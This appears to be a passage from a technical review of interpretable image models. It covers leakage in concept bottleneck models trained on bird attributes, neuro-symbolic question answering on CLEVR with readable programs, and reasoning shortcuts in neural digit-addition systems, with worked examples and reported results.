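Not all of the audit's drop from 72% to 43% is leakage. A small patch cannot contain a whole wing or the outline of a bird, so the local detectors are also worse at finding attributes that are present. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the networks may differ in more than patch size. The match with the 37% reference is also loose. The 33-pixel model scores 42.8% when trained on species-level labels and 25.2% on per-image labels, and they count both as close to the reference.

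### Where the detectors respond

Using patches makes it possible to trace each score to the exact square that produced it. CUB also records where the beak, wings, tail and other parts are in each photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the strongest response to "yellow wing" was near a wing. They counted a response as correct if it fell within about 34 pixels of the right part, and tested only attributes that were present and that the model had detected.

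With species-level labels, the model passed for 80% of head and bill attributes, but for only 21% of wing attributes, 18% of body attributes and 1% of tail attributes. It was mostly responding to the head, which differs a lot between species. Under these labels, anything that identifies the species predicts every attribute equally well. When trained on per-image labels, the model passed for 59% of head attributes, 39% of wing attributes, 46% of body attributes and 8% of tail attributes. Restricting a detector to a small patch therefore stops it from using the whole bird, but the detector can still use the wrong patch.

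The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes and measured how far that attribute's score fell. This test works for any model, including ones that process the whole image. The embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, and by about half as much when a random area was blurred instead. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the attribute scores, which were almost unchanged, would not have shown why.

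The 33-pixel model's scores changed much more, but they run from −1 to 1, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average. Blurring other body parts lowered the scores of their attributes by only 0.135, which fits the finding that those scores often came from the head.

These tests also matter for corrections, although the audit did not try any. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the label predictor has learned to use it as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score by looking at the beak replaces that evidence with a judgment about the beak's shape.

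### When the names make no difference

As Tapli and colleagues showed with their random strings, some concept models work even when the names are nonsense. Matrix algebra shows why. Let z be the list of d image features, W_c the matrix that produces K concept scores, and W_f the matrix that produces the class totals. Then

class totals = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

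It also works in the other direction. Take any linear classifier W that ignores concepts altogether. If different feature lists always give different concept scores, there is a matrix W_c⁺ that undoes W_c, so that W_c⁺W_c is the identity matrix. Setting W_f = W W_c⁺ gives

W_f W_c = W W_c⁺ W_c = W

and the concept model reproduces the classifier exactly. This needs at least d concepts, and they must not be redundant. It needs nothing from their names.

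Suppose there are two image features, z₁ and z₂, and two concepts with nonsense names. The score for "yeoxs" is z₁ + z₂ and the score for "hboxpfschan" is z₁ − z₂. An ordinary classifier gives some species the total 3z₁ + z₂. The concept model gets the same total by adding twice the "yeoxs" score to the "hboxpfschan" score. The printed explanation would be "yeoxs, and to a lesser extent hboxpfschan", and the arithmetic would be correct.

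With fewer than d concepts, the scores lose part of the feature list, and the model can only reproduce classifiers that don't depend on the lost part. It is often easy to use at least d concepts, though. Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 for ImageNet, while a standard ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features. But they limited each class to a few dozen concepts, which rules out many choices of W_f, so the exact result may not hold for their model.

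In practice, an approximate version is enough to cause problems. Besides the random strings, Tapli and colleagues tried Roman law terms such as "jurisprudentes" and got much the same result. All the information passed through the concept layer, as designed, but the layer explained nothing.

The remedy they propose, a nonlinear step in the concept encoder, blocks the algebraic shortcut. They say it also forces predictions to pass genuinely through the concepts, but the encoders in the bird audit were deep nonlinear networks, and their scores still carried species information from the wrong parts of the bird.

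Tapli and colleagues also propose a check on the list of concepts before training. They measure how well each phrase fits each picture with an image-text model, turn the results for one picture into proportions p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

A low value means that a few concepts stand out for each picture, while an irrelevant list of concepts tends to give a flatter spread. This can identify a bad list early, but it cannot show what a trained detector will respond to.

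### The case for allowing some leakage

Most of the literature treats leakage as a defect to remove. Later work cites *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2026) for the point that a concept's representation can carry other information even when the model predicts the concept accurately, so a correction may affect the model in ways the person did not intend.

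Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, thinks the field has gone too far. His argument starts from completeness, the condition that the input X adds nothing once the concepts C are known:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Lists of attributes are rarely complete in practice, because labels cost money and nobody can foresee every property that will matter. A model that can use only the listed attributes therefore loses accuracy. He argues that few people will use an inaccurate model just because it is readable, so builders should let the model use the missing information but control how it does so.

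To test this, he kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, chosen at random, which left 22 attributes. An independently trained concept bottleneck model, his example of a model with very little leakage, reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 attribute scores reached 73.3%. Both models detected the attributes about equally well. On a measure of how reliably a bird with an attribute scores higher for it than a bird without it, the model with the side channel scored 93.65% and the other 93.90%.

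The incomplete attribute list probably doesn't account for the whole 26-point difference. Marcou and colleagues cut the attributes down to 22 by the same procedure and gave the true values to a linear classifier, which named 84.9% of the birds correctly. The strict model gets more than half of its birds wrong, so many of its errors must come from misreading the 22 attributes. The unnamed units probably make up for those errors as well as for the missing attributes, so better detectors might recover some of the same accuracy without a side channel.

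Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and writes R for all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In the bird example, the unnamed units should contain whatever the photograph reveals about the species beyond the listed attributes. The second condition, localization, is

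I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. This says that the part a person can edit should add as much about the species as the true attribute does. If the unnamed units held a second copy of "red belly", the editable score would add nothing, and correcting it would have little effect.

To encourage both conditions, he adds a term to the training loss:

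L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

For each training photograph, the model replaces all its concept scores with the true values, leaves the unnamed units as they are, and computes the species again. L_int is the error of this second prediction. Independent training is similar, but its label predictor has no unnamed units.

The connection with sufficiency is short to derive. Once the scores hold the true values, the label predictor has C and R to work with. The lowest average error it can reach, measured as cross-entropy, is the remaining uncertainty about the species:

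H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C). As a result, the unnamed units come to hold information about the label that the attributes leave out. The derivation assumes that corrections already reach the right part of the representation and that the label predictor is flexible enough.

Espinosa Zarlenga has no such proof for localization, but he hypothesizes that it happens because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true attributes are repeatedly supplied in the same places during training, reading them there is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere. To illustrate this, he trained an ordinary network with L_int and no loss for predicting attributes, substituting the true attribute values into 22 of its units. Correcting those units then improved the network's answers, and the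 units' own activations had come to track the attributes, scoring 80.8% on the same measure of detection.

The extra term matters a great deal for large side channels. When he corrected the attributes in his model with 500 unnamed units, accuracy rose steadily with the term but did not rise without it. Marcou and colleagues found the same in a different design, also with 500 unnamed units. The detectors were about equally good with and without the term, so the difference was in whether the label predictor used the corrected values.

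He also checked whether the accurate side-channel model used attributes in the same way as the strict one. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, although the side-channel model had 522 inputs. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a side-channel model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Given the overlap of 4.31, he asks why anyone would call the strict model interpretable but not the accurate side-channel model.

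The strict model's species prediction follows entirely from 22 scores that a person can read. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions if its list of attributes is incomplete. That seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model chose that species. The strict model may be wrong about the bird because it lacks an attribute, but its scores and weights still fully account for its answer. The other model's answer also depends on 500 unnamed numbers, and similar top weights do not show how much those numbers contributed to a particular answer.

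His measure of detection has another weakness. It uses species-level labels, so a detector can do well by responding to the bird's head. He considers the worry that leakage helps models exploit accidental patterns in the data legitimate, but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

L_int measures the error after every attribute has its true value, but in practice a radiologist or birdwatcher will correct two or three scores and leave the rest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some attributes have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, which partly revises his own proposal.

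They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in the model's average error:

η(S) = (error after correcting S) − (error with no corrections)

A positive value means true information made the model worse. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

The proof uses a small example with one named concept C and one missing property U, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is Y = C + bU for some number b. The encoder misreads C with probability p. The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the encoder's reading of C and 0 if they match. As long as nobody changes the reading, the label predictor can recover U perfectly from the reading and the side channel.

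If b = 3, C = 1 and U = 1, the correct answer is 4. Suppose the encoder wrongly predicts that C is 0. U differs from that prediction, so the side channel stores 1. The label predictor then computes U as 1 and outputs 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, which is off by 1. If a person corrects C to 1, the side channel still stores 1, so the label predictor computes U as 0 and outputs 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, which is off by 3.

Averaged over all cases, the squared error rises from p to b²p. With an encoder that errs 1% of the time, the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. Increasing b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

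The theorem rules out using the two conditions as a guarantee, but it doesn't undermine L_int. L_int measures the error after correction, which is what goes wrong in this example, so training on it would push the side channel towards storing U itself. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections, because corrections also depend on the label predictor.

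The experiments are more damaging because they test L_int directly. In a simulation with five named concepts and up to 15 missing ones, Verghese and colleagues tried every order of making the five corrections. Without special training, 84% of the orders raised the error at some point above its level with no corrections. L_int fixed this problem for the end of the sequence, when all five corrections had been made, but some points along the way were still harmful.

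The bird experiment used 80 sets of 50 attributes drawn from the per-image annotations. For each set, a side-channel model was trained in three ways and tested with 512 random orders of correction. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders included a harmful point. Harm was more common when the attributes left more of the species information unexplained.

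They therefore added a second term, which penalises any single correction that increases the error:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S plus concept i) − ℓ(S))

Here ℓ(S) is the error on one photograph after correcting the concepts in S. Checking every combination of 50 attributes is impossible, so training uses a few chosen at random. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the attribute scores, which might otherwise drift from their labels as training reduces the penalty.

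With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the largest increase in loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. Attribute predictions were slightly worse than with ordinary training, as mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.146.

The problem looks worse in the percentages than in the losses, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises at any point by any amount, and most of these rises were small. But an average over many photographs can hide cases where a true correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. People also choose what to correct, and Verghese and colleagues note that their random orders do not reflect this.

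They suspect that harm arises because a correction changes the named scores and leaves the side channel as it was. The label predictor then receives a combination it rarely or never saw in training. Marcou and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the unnamed units change too. Their model learns how its concept scores and unnamed units vary together, in the form of a joint normal distribution. When a person corrects the concepts, the model shifts its expectation for the unnamed units from μ_r to

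μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where z_c holds the corrected concept values, μ_c the values the model had expected, Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary with each other, and Σ_rc how the unnamed units vary with the concepts. If a unit tends to be high when "red belly" is high, correcting "red belly" upwards raises that unit as well.

With 22 bird attributes and 20 unnamed units, this model named 68.2% of the species correctly, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without unnamed units. Accuracy rose above 90% once all the attributes had their true values. Marcou and colleagues report average accuracy as corrections accumulate, not how often a correction does harm, so their results do not show whether the design solves the problem that Verghese and colleagues found. They also warn that a correction will hardly change the unnamed units if the learned link between concepts and those units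 is weak.

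## Answering questions about a scene with a vision module and a program

A row of attribute scores describing one bird cannot record that one object is to the left of another. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about a picture. Its intermediate representation is a table of objects and their positions. One neural network turns the picture into the table, a second turns the question into a short program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program on the table. Unlike the label predictor of a bird model, the interpreter has no learned weights.

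### A test set of coloured solids

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 100,000 rendered pictures and almost a million generated questions about them. Each picture shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each object is large or small, is made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colours.

CLEVR is meant to prevent a kind of guessing that works on ordinary photographs. People often ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, so a network can learn to answer "snow" without looking at the image. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

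Every picture comes with the list of objects used to render it, and every question comes with a program that gives the right answer when run on that list. Researchers can therefore check a system's intermediate steps as well as its answers. The programs belong to 90 families, each with its own template.

### From picture to table to answer

Yi and colleagues' vision module starts with Mask R-CNN, a standard object-detection network, which outlines each object and labels its size, shape, material and colour. It discards any detection with a confidence below 0.9. Another network takes the outlined object and the whole picture and estimates the object's coordinates. The researchers trained both networks on 4,000 rendered pictures with complete labels.

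The question parser reads the question and writes a program, which is a sequence of steps. It first learned from a small number of questions paired with correct programs. Then it wrote programs for many more questions and received a reward whenever running the program gave the right answer. The interpreter is a set of Python functions, one for each kind of step.

Take the question "How many metal things are left of the green cylinder?" and this invented table:

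| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Sphere | Metal | Red | 1 |
| 2 | Small | Cube | Rubber | Blue | 3 |
| 3 | Large | Cylinder | Rubber | Green | 5 |
| 4 | Small | Sphere | Metal | Yellow | 8 |

The next table shows each step of the program, first with the correct scene table and then with one perception error, where the vision module recorded the blue cube as metal.

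| Step | Output | Output with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Take all objects | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Keep the green ones | 3 | 3 |
| Keep the cylinders | 3 | 3 |
| Take the only object left | 3 | 3 |
| Find everything to its left | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Keep the metal ones | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Count | 1 | 2 |

A person who doubts the answer "2" can work backwards through the right-hand column. The count includes objects 1 and 2, so the system must have recorded both as metal, but the blue cube in the picture is matte. Correcting the cube's material in the table and rerunning the program gives the right answer. If the error had instead come from the question parser writing "right" instead of "left", the table would match the picture and the mistake would be visible in the program.

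Some errors stop the program. Suppose the vision module records a red metal sphere as rubber, and the question is what colour the metal object left of the cylinder is. No object passes the filter, so the next step has no object to process. When one step's output does not fit the next, the interpreter raises an error flag and the system picks a possible answer at random. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell that it was a guess.

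A missing object is harder to notice than a wrong word. If the detector is only 0.89 confident about the red sphere, the sphere doesn't appear in the table or in any step of the trace. To find the omission, a person has to compare the whole table with the picture, which is easy with four solids and much harder with a busy street.

The leakage found in the bird models is unlikely here. Yi and colleagues' interpreter cannot learn a hidden code like the one for crows and ravens, because it only matches words and compares coordinates, and the vision part never trains on the answers. Each picture's table takes up less than 100 bytes, while systems with a neural executor have to store the picture or at least 20,000 bytes of its features.

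### Accuracy and the number of programs

| System | Annotated programs | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 90 | 74.4% |
| Yi and colleagues | 180 | 89.5% |
| Yi and colleagues | 270 | 99.8% |
| MAC, a neural network without explicit programs | 0 | 98.9% |
| TbD, explicit programs with neural steps | 700,000 | 99.1% |
| People | – | 92.6% |

Yi and colleagues first trained their parser on 270 annotated programs, three per question family, and then on the full set of questions and answers. The system answered almost perfectly, so separating vision from reasoning did not reduce accuracy on this task. The comparison with MAC is not quite even, because they also trained the vision module on 4,000 fully labelled pictures.

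A system can also reach the right answer with a wrong program. Yi and colleagues compared their parser with IEP, an earlier system that generates programs and runs them with a neural executor. With 9,000 annotated programs, IEP recovered only about half of the correct programs, and it tended to produce long, wrong ones that still led to the right answer. Yi and colleagues' parser recovered 88% of the correct programs with 500 annotations and nearly all of them with 9,000. Its failures include a program that finds everything in front of a brown object and then needlessly intersects the result with the set of all objects.

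### When the colours and shapes change partners

The separation was most useful in a test the system initially failed. In one version of CLEVR, all the cubes in the training pictures are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all the cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap these colours. Yi and colleagues' system scored 99.8% on new pictures with the training colours but only 63.9% after the swap. Several neural systems did better on the swapped colours, and the best scored 78.8%.

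The researchers traced the failure to the vision part, which had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. When they gave its shape recogniser greyscale pictures, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 98.4% without any training on swapped colours. They also tried replacing the vision part with one trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures, keeping the question parser and interpreter, and accuracy reached 99.7%. The bird audit found a similar problem, in which detectors for wings and tails responded to the head. The shape recogniser was simpler to repair because no later stage had adapted to its faulty labels.

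Retraining only on the swapped pictures raised accuracy on them to 98.9% but lowered accuracy on pictures with the original colours to 64.9%. The vision module needed examples of both kinds of picture to stop using colour as a clue to shape.

The system's accuracy also dropped when people wrote the questions about CLEVR pictures. With 18,000 annotated programs, it scored 67.0%, about the same as IEP's 66.6%. With only 100 programs, it scored 60.2%, against IEP's 38.7%. Since the pictures still came from CLEVR, most of the drop must come from the wording or from questions that the available program steps cannot express.

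### Learning the concepts from answers

Labelling every object in 4,000 pictures is easy when a computer drew them, but expensive for photographs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on pictures, questions and answers, without the attribute labels or annotated programs.

Their system represents each object as a vector. A small learned function for each attribute, such as ShapeOf, converts this vector into another one that is meant to carry only the shape. Each concept also has a learned vector, and the system compares the two:

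P(object o is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

Here cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants. With the invented values γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27.

The program now passes along a probability for each object instead of a definite list. A small change to a vector then produces a small change in the answer, so training can use the error in the answer to adjust the vectors.

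Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a green sphere, the question is "What is the shape of the red object?", and the answer is "cube". Training adjusts the vectors for "red" and "cube" so that the program is more likely to pick the red object and call it a cube. This picture alone cannot distinguish redness from being a cube, but a later picture with a red sphere can. Mao and colleagues started with questions about single objects in scenes of at most three objects, then added spatial relations, then complex questions, and finally trained all the parts together. They found this order essential.

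The system reached 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 pictures. With a tenth of CLEVR's training pictures, MAC reached 67.3% and TbD 54.2%. The system's labels for colour, shape, size and material were about 99% correct, so on CLEVR the learned concepts matched their names. This match depends on enough varied questions, because a system trained only on answers can also learn the wrong meanings, as a later case with handwritten digits shows.

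The object detector in Mao and colleagues' system was first trained on 4,000 rendered images with a box drawn around each object, so the system had help deciding what counts as an object. Their claim that the system needs no annotations on images, which *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) repeats, is therefore slightly overstated.

It handled larger scenes well. After training on pictures with fewer than six objects and on fairly simple questions, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size, compared with 91.9% for TbD. It also scored 98.9% after the colour swap, but this is not directly comparable with Yi and colleagues' 63.9% because the researchers used attribute functions they had trained beforehand and then frozen.

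### Visible programs with neural steps

In an older design, people can read the program, but neural networks carry out its steps. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) assembled a new network for each question from a stock of small modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules mark the red regions and the circles on separate heatmaps of the picture. A third shifts the circle heatmap upwards, a fourth combines the two heatmaps, and the last decides whether anything remains.

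Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on the final answers. They call the module names "a notational convenience", because nothing forces the "cat" module to detect cats rather than couches, or the "and" module to compute an overlap. Marra and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14, but a generic network that receives the two numbers can learn to combine them differently.

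On simple coloured shapes, the module network scored 90.6%, compared with 65.3% for a monolithic network, and the modules the researchers examined behaved as their names suggested. On photographs, the modules alone scored only 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the modules' answers with those of a question-only network, which raised accuracy to 54.8%. The added network is a side channel that can answer "brown" to any question about the colour of a bear, and someone reading the displayed program would still get the impression that the system had located and examined the bear.

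*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured whether each module performs the operation it is named for. The task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks that the two numbers are equal. In one example, the "find dogs" module missed a dog that was not black. It was doing part of the filtering meant for the "black" filter, but the system still gave the right answer.

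They drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples and compared them with the boxes each module had selected. They supplied the correct programs, so a misread question could not explain a bad result. They scored the modules with F1, calculated here on boxes instead of attributes. If a photograph shows three dogs and "find dogs" returns only the two black ones, every selected box is correct but one dog is missing, so F1 is 0.8.

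A module network with 71.2% accuracy had an average F1 of only 0.11, although the boxes available to it would have allowed 0.89. In one case, the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counting module still produced the correct count of three. A monolithic network reached 71.7% accuracy, so using a visible program lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, but the program was a poor guide to what the modules had done.

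Subramanian and colleagues made three changes. The original counting module received image features as well as the other modules' selections, so it could do their work itself. They replaced it with one that receives only the selected boxes, their probabilities and how much they overlap. They also gave each module only its own part of the sentence. Previously, in a sentence about llamas eating, "find llamas" had found none, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Finally, they trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on other photographs with labelled objects. Together the changes raised F1 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

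The average F1 of 0.47 is still only about half the maximum, and scores varied widely between objects. F1 was 0.71 for finding dogs, a common subject in the photographs, but 0.05 for safety pins. The more faithful image models also generalised no better to new kinds of program, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

The result was different for questions about written passages. The researchers trained a module network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Training some intermediate steps directly raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. Giving the text model a module that could answer directly from the passage, without visible steps, raised the overall score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful.

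Yi and colleagues' interpreter avoids this problem. Its colour filter is a line of code that selects the table rows containing a given colour word, so it cannot do another step's work. However, the filter works only if that word is already in the table.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

In the paper that introduced CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues anticipated the main objection to such systems. They warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well there but "will not generalize to real-world settings". CLEVR has a complete list of concepts because its builders chose every shape, colour and relation in it, but no such list exists for photographs. One question in Andreas and colleagues' data is whether some people are "most likely experiencing a work day". Their parser reduced it to be(people, likely), and even a system with a perfect parser would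 need a column in its scene table for whether people are experiencing a work day.

Even a small change in the type of scene requires new work. To handle scenes from the video game Minecraft, Yi and colleagues defined new columns, such as the direction a creature faces, and new program steps. Accuracy reached 87.3% with 500 annotated programs, and most of the errors involved objects that were largely hidden behind others. Mao and colleagues tested their learner on real photographs, using a ready-made language parser and object detector. Its accuracy was only comparable to that of MAC and a simple neural baseline, without the large advantage it had on CLEVR when training data was limited.

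Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, show how easily the table can be wrong. They trained a vision module on plain CLEVR scenes and then adapted it to a version of the dataset with textured surfaces. The adapted module recognised 91% of shapes and 98.5% of sizes, but only 22% of colours.

They also varied how many of the 70,000 plain training pictures had labels, and passed the resulting tables to a program that searches for logical rules. With 1% of the pictures labelled, the colour column was right only 21.8% of the time. The program could still learn the rule "contains a yellow sphere", but it ran out of time on "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which it could learn once around 25% of the pictures had labels. It failed to learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% labelled, but succeeded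 with 75%.

Small errors add up across a table. With labels on every picture, the vision module identified each of the four attributes correctly 91% to 99% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four entries would be right for about 81% of objects, and the whole table for a six-object scene would be right only about 29% of the time. Answers can be more accurate than that because many questions need only a few entries, but a long chain of reasoning needs a very accurate table.

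AbdAlmageed (2026), in *SoftReason*, calls the step from perception to symbols in the systems of Yi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues brittle, because an error there can remove a fact before reasoning begins. He proposes keeping a probability for every candidate fact throughout the reasoning. A doubtful fact, such as the presence of the sphere that fell just below the detection threshold, then stays available, and errors in the answer can also train the perception part. However, his system learns its rules as weighted mixtures of relations, which are harder to read than Yi and colleagues' Python functions, and it still needs someone to supply the list of relations.

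Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, sees that list as the central difficulty. He argues that experts can write the symbols for a narrow field, but not for everything a general-purpose language model covers. His example is Cyc, an attempt begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand. He suggests merging the many symbol systems that already exist in separate fields. He also doubts that symbols suit all knowledge, since whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree rather than rules.

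### Letting a language model write the program

Language models can translate ordinary wording into a formal program, which removes the need to train a parser for each new set of questions. AbdAlmageed describes two systems that do this for text. In LINC, a language model translates the premises of an argument into logic, and a theorem prover does the reasoning. Logic-LM works similarly, but the language model can also revise its translation.

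ViperGPT, which Surís, Menon and Vondrick presented in 2023, applies the idea to photographs. A language model writes a short Python program that calls existing vision networks, for example to find every object that matches a phrase. The phrase can be almost anything, so nobody has to fix the columns of a table in advance. The vision networks are not trained together on the final answers, so they can't learn to do each other's tasks the way Subramanian and colleagues' modules did.

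With an open vocabulary, however, the name of a step doesn't guarantee what it detects, a problem that CLIP-based bird concepts also have. A step that looks for "people at work" returns a neural network's response to that phrase. A program may also pass a whole question to a vision network that answers it directly. The trace then has only one readable line, and the user can't check how the network reached its answer. How much a user can learn from the trace therefore depends on how finely the program divides the question and on whether someone has tested the networks it calls.

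The CLEVR accuracy figures do not show how program-writing systems compare with current vision-language models, which are monolithic networks trained on far more pictures and text. Tiwari and colleagues compared their two-stage approach with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on photographs of skin lesions. With labels on 1% of the training pictures, their vision module was more robust to a change of data set. But DINOv2 does not process language, and they compared how well each system recognises concepts, not how well it answers questions.

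## Adding handwritten digits with symbols that mean the wrong thing

Mao and colleagues' system learned what "cube" means from questions and answers alone, but only because the questions were varied enough to rule out other meanings. With less variety, a system can give the right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. Handwritten digits make a good test case because there are so few symbols that we can use simple arithmetic to find every wrong meaning that fits the answers.

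DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines neural networks with logical rules. In its digit-addition task, a network classifies two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a fixed rule adds the results. The training data give only the sum, so images of a 4 and a 5 come with the answer 9 but no labels for the individual digits. Yi and colleagues avoided this difficulty with CLEVR by training their vision module on fully labelled pictures.

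### How the sum trains the network

The same network processes each image separately and outputs a probability for each digit. The probability of a sum s is

P(s) = Σ P(first image is a) × P(second image is b), over all pairs with a + b = s

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), gives the same formula for rules in general. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it.

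Suppose the network sees a 2 and a 3 early in training, and the correct sum is 5. It might give the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 2, 0.3 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 4, and the second image a probability of 0.5 of being a 3, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 1.

| Digits that add up to 5 | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 73% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 22% |
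| 4 and 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 5% |

The total is 0.41. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log P(s). If the network converts its raw outputs to probabilities in the usual way, with softmax, training pushes each digit's raw output in proportion to that digit's share in the last column minus its current probability. For the first image, this difference is 0.73 − 0.60 = +0.13 for the digit 2, −0.08 for 3 and −0.05 for 4, so the network becomes more confident that the image is a 2.

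That change is right only because the network already favoured 2. If it had initially favoured "3 and 2" by the same margin, the same calculation would have made it more confident in the wrong digits. Any pair that adds up to 5 gives the correct sum, so training strengthens whichever of those pairs the network already favours.

### Four sums and three readings

With enough different sums, a wrong reading of the digits eventually produces a wrong answer. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) uses a task with too few sums for this to happen. The task has only the digits 0 to 4, and the training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.

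Let r(2) be the digit that the network outputs for images of a 2, and so on. The pair 0 + 0 = 0 forces r(0) to be 0, and 0 + 1 = 1 then forces r(1) to be 1. The other two pairs require

r(2) + r(3) = 5 and r(2) + r(4) = 6

Choosing r(2) settles the other two. If r(2) were 0 or 1, r(4) would have to be 6 or 5, which is out of range. That leaves three possibilities:

| Output for images of 2, 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 (not in training) |
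|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings give the right answer for every training pair. Neither more images of the same four pairs nor a more accurate addition rule would help. If the network could output any digit from 0 to 9, six readings would fit instead of three.

Marconato and colleagues call the two wrong readings reasoning shortcuts. A system takes a reasoning shortcut when it gives accurate answers that obey the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. This differs from leakage in the bird models, where a score carries information beyond what its name describes. Here the addition rule receives only two digits, but they are the wrong ones.

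A shortcut also interferes with corrections. Under the reading 3, 2, 3, the system labels an image of a 2 as "3" and an image of a 3 as "2", and gets the correct sum of 5. If a person correctly changes the first label to "2", the sum becomes 2 + 2 = 4, which is wrong. The sum is right again only when the person also corrects the second label.

Either wrong reading would give the correct sum for every new image of the training pairs. Across all 25 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 4, it would give the correct sum for only 8: the training pairs, their reversals, and 1 + 1.

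Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on this task and measured how often they recognised individual digits. NeurASP, which combines a neural network with a logic solver, reached 41.0% when given the ordinary rule of addition. In MNIST's test set, 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the digits from 0 to 4, so a system that recognised those two and misread every 2, 3 and 4 would get about the same score. The figure is an average over ten runs, so probably few of them, if any, learned to read all five digits correctly.

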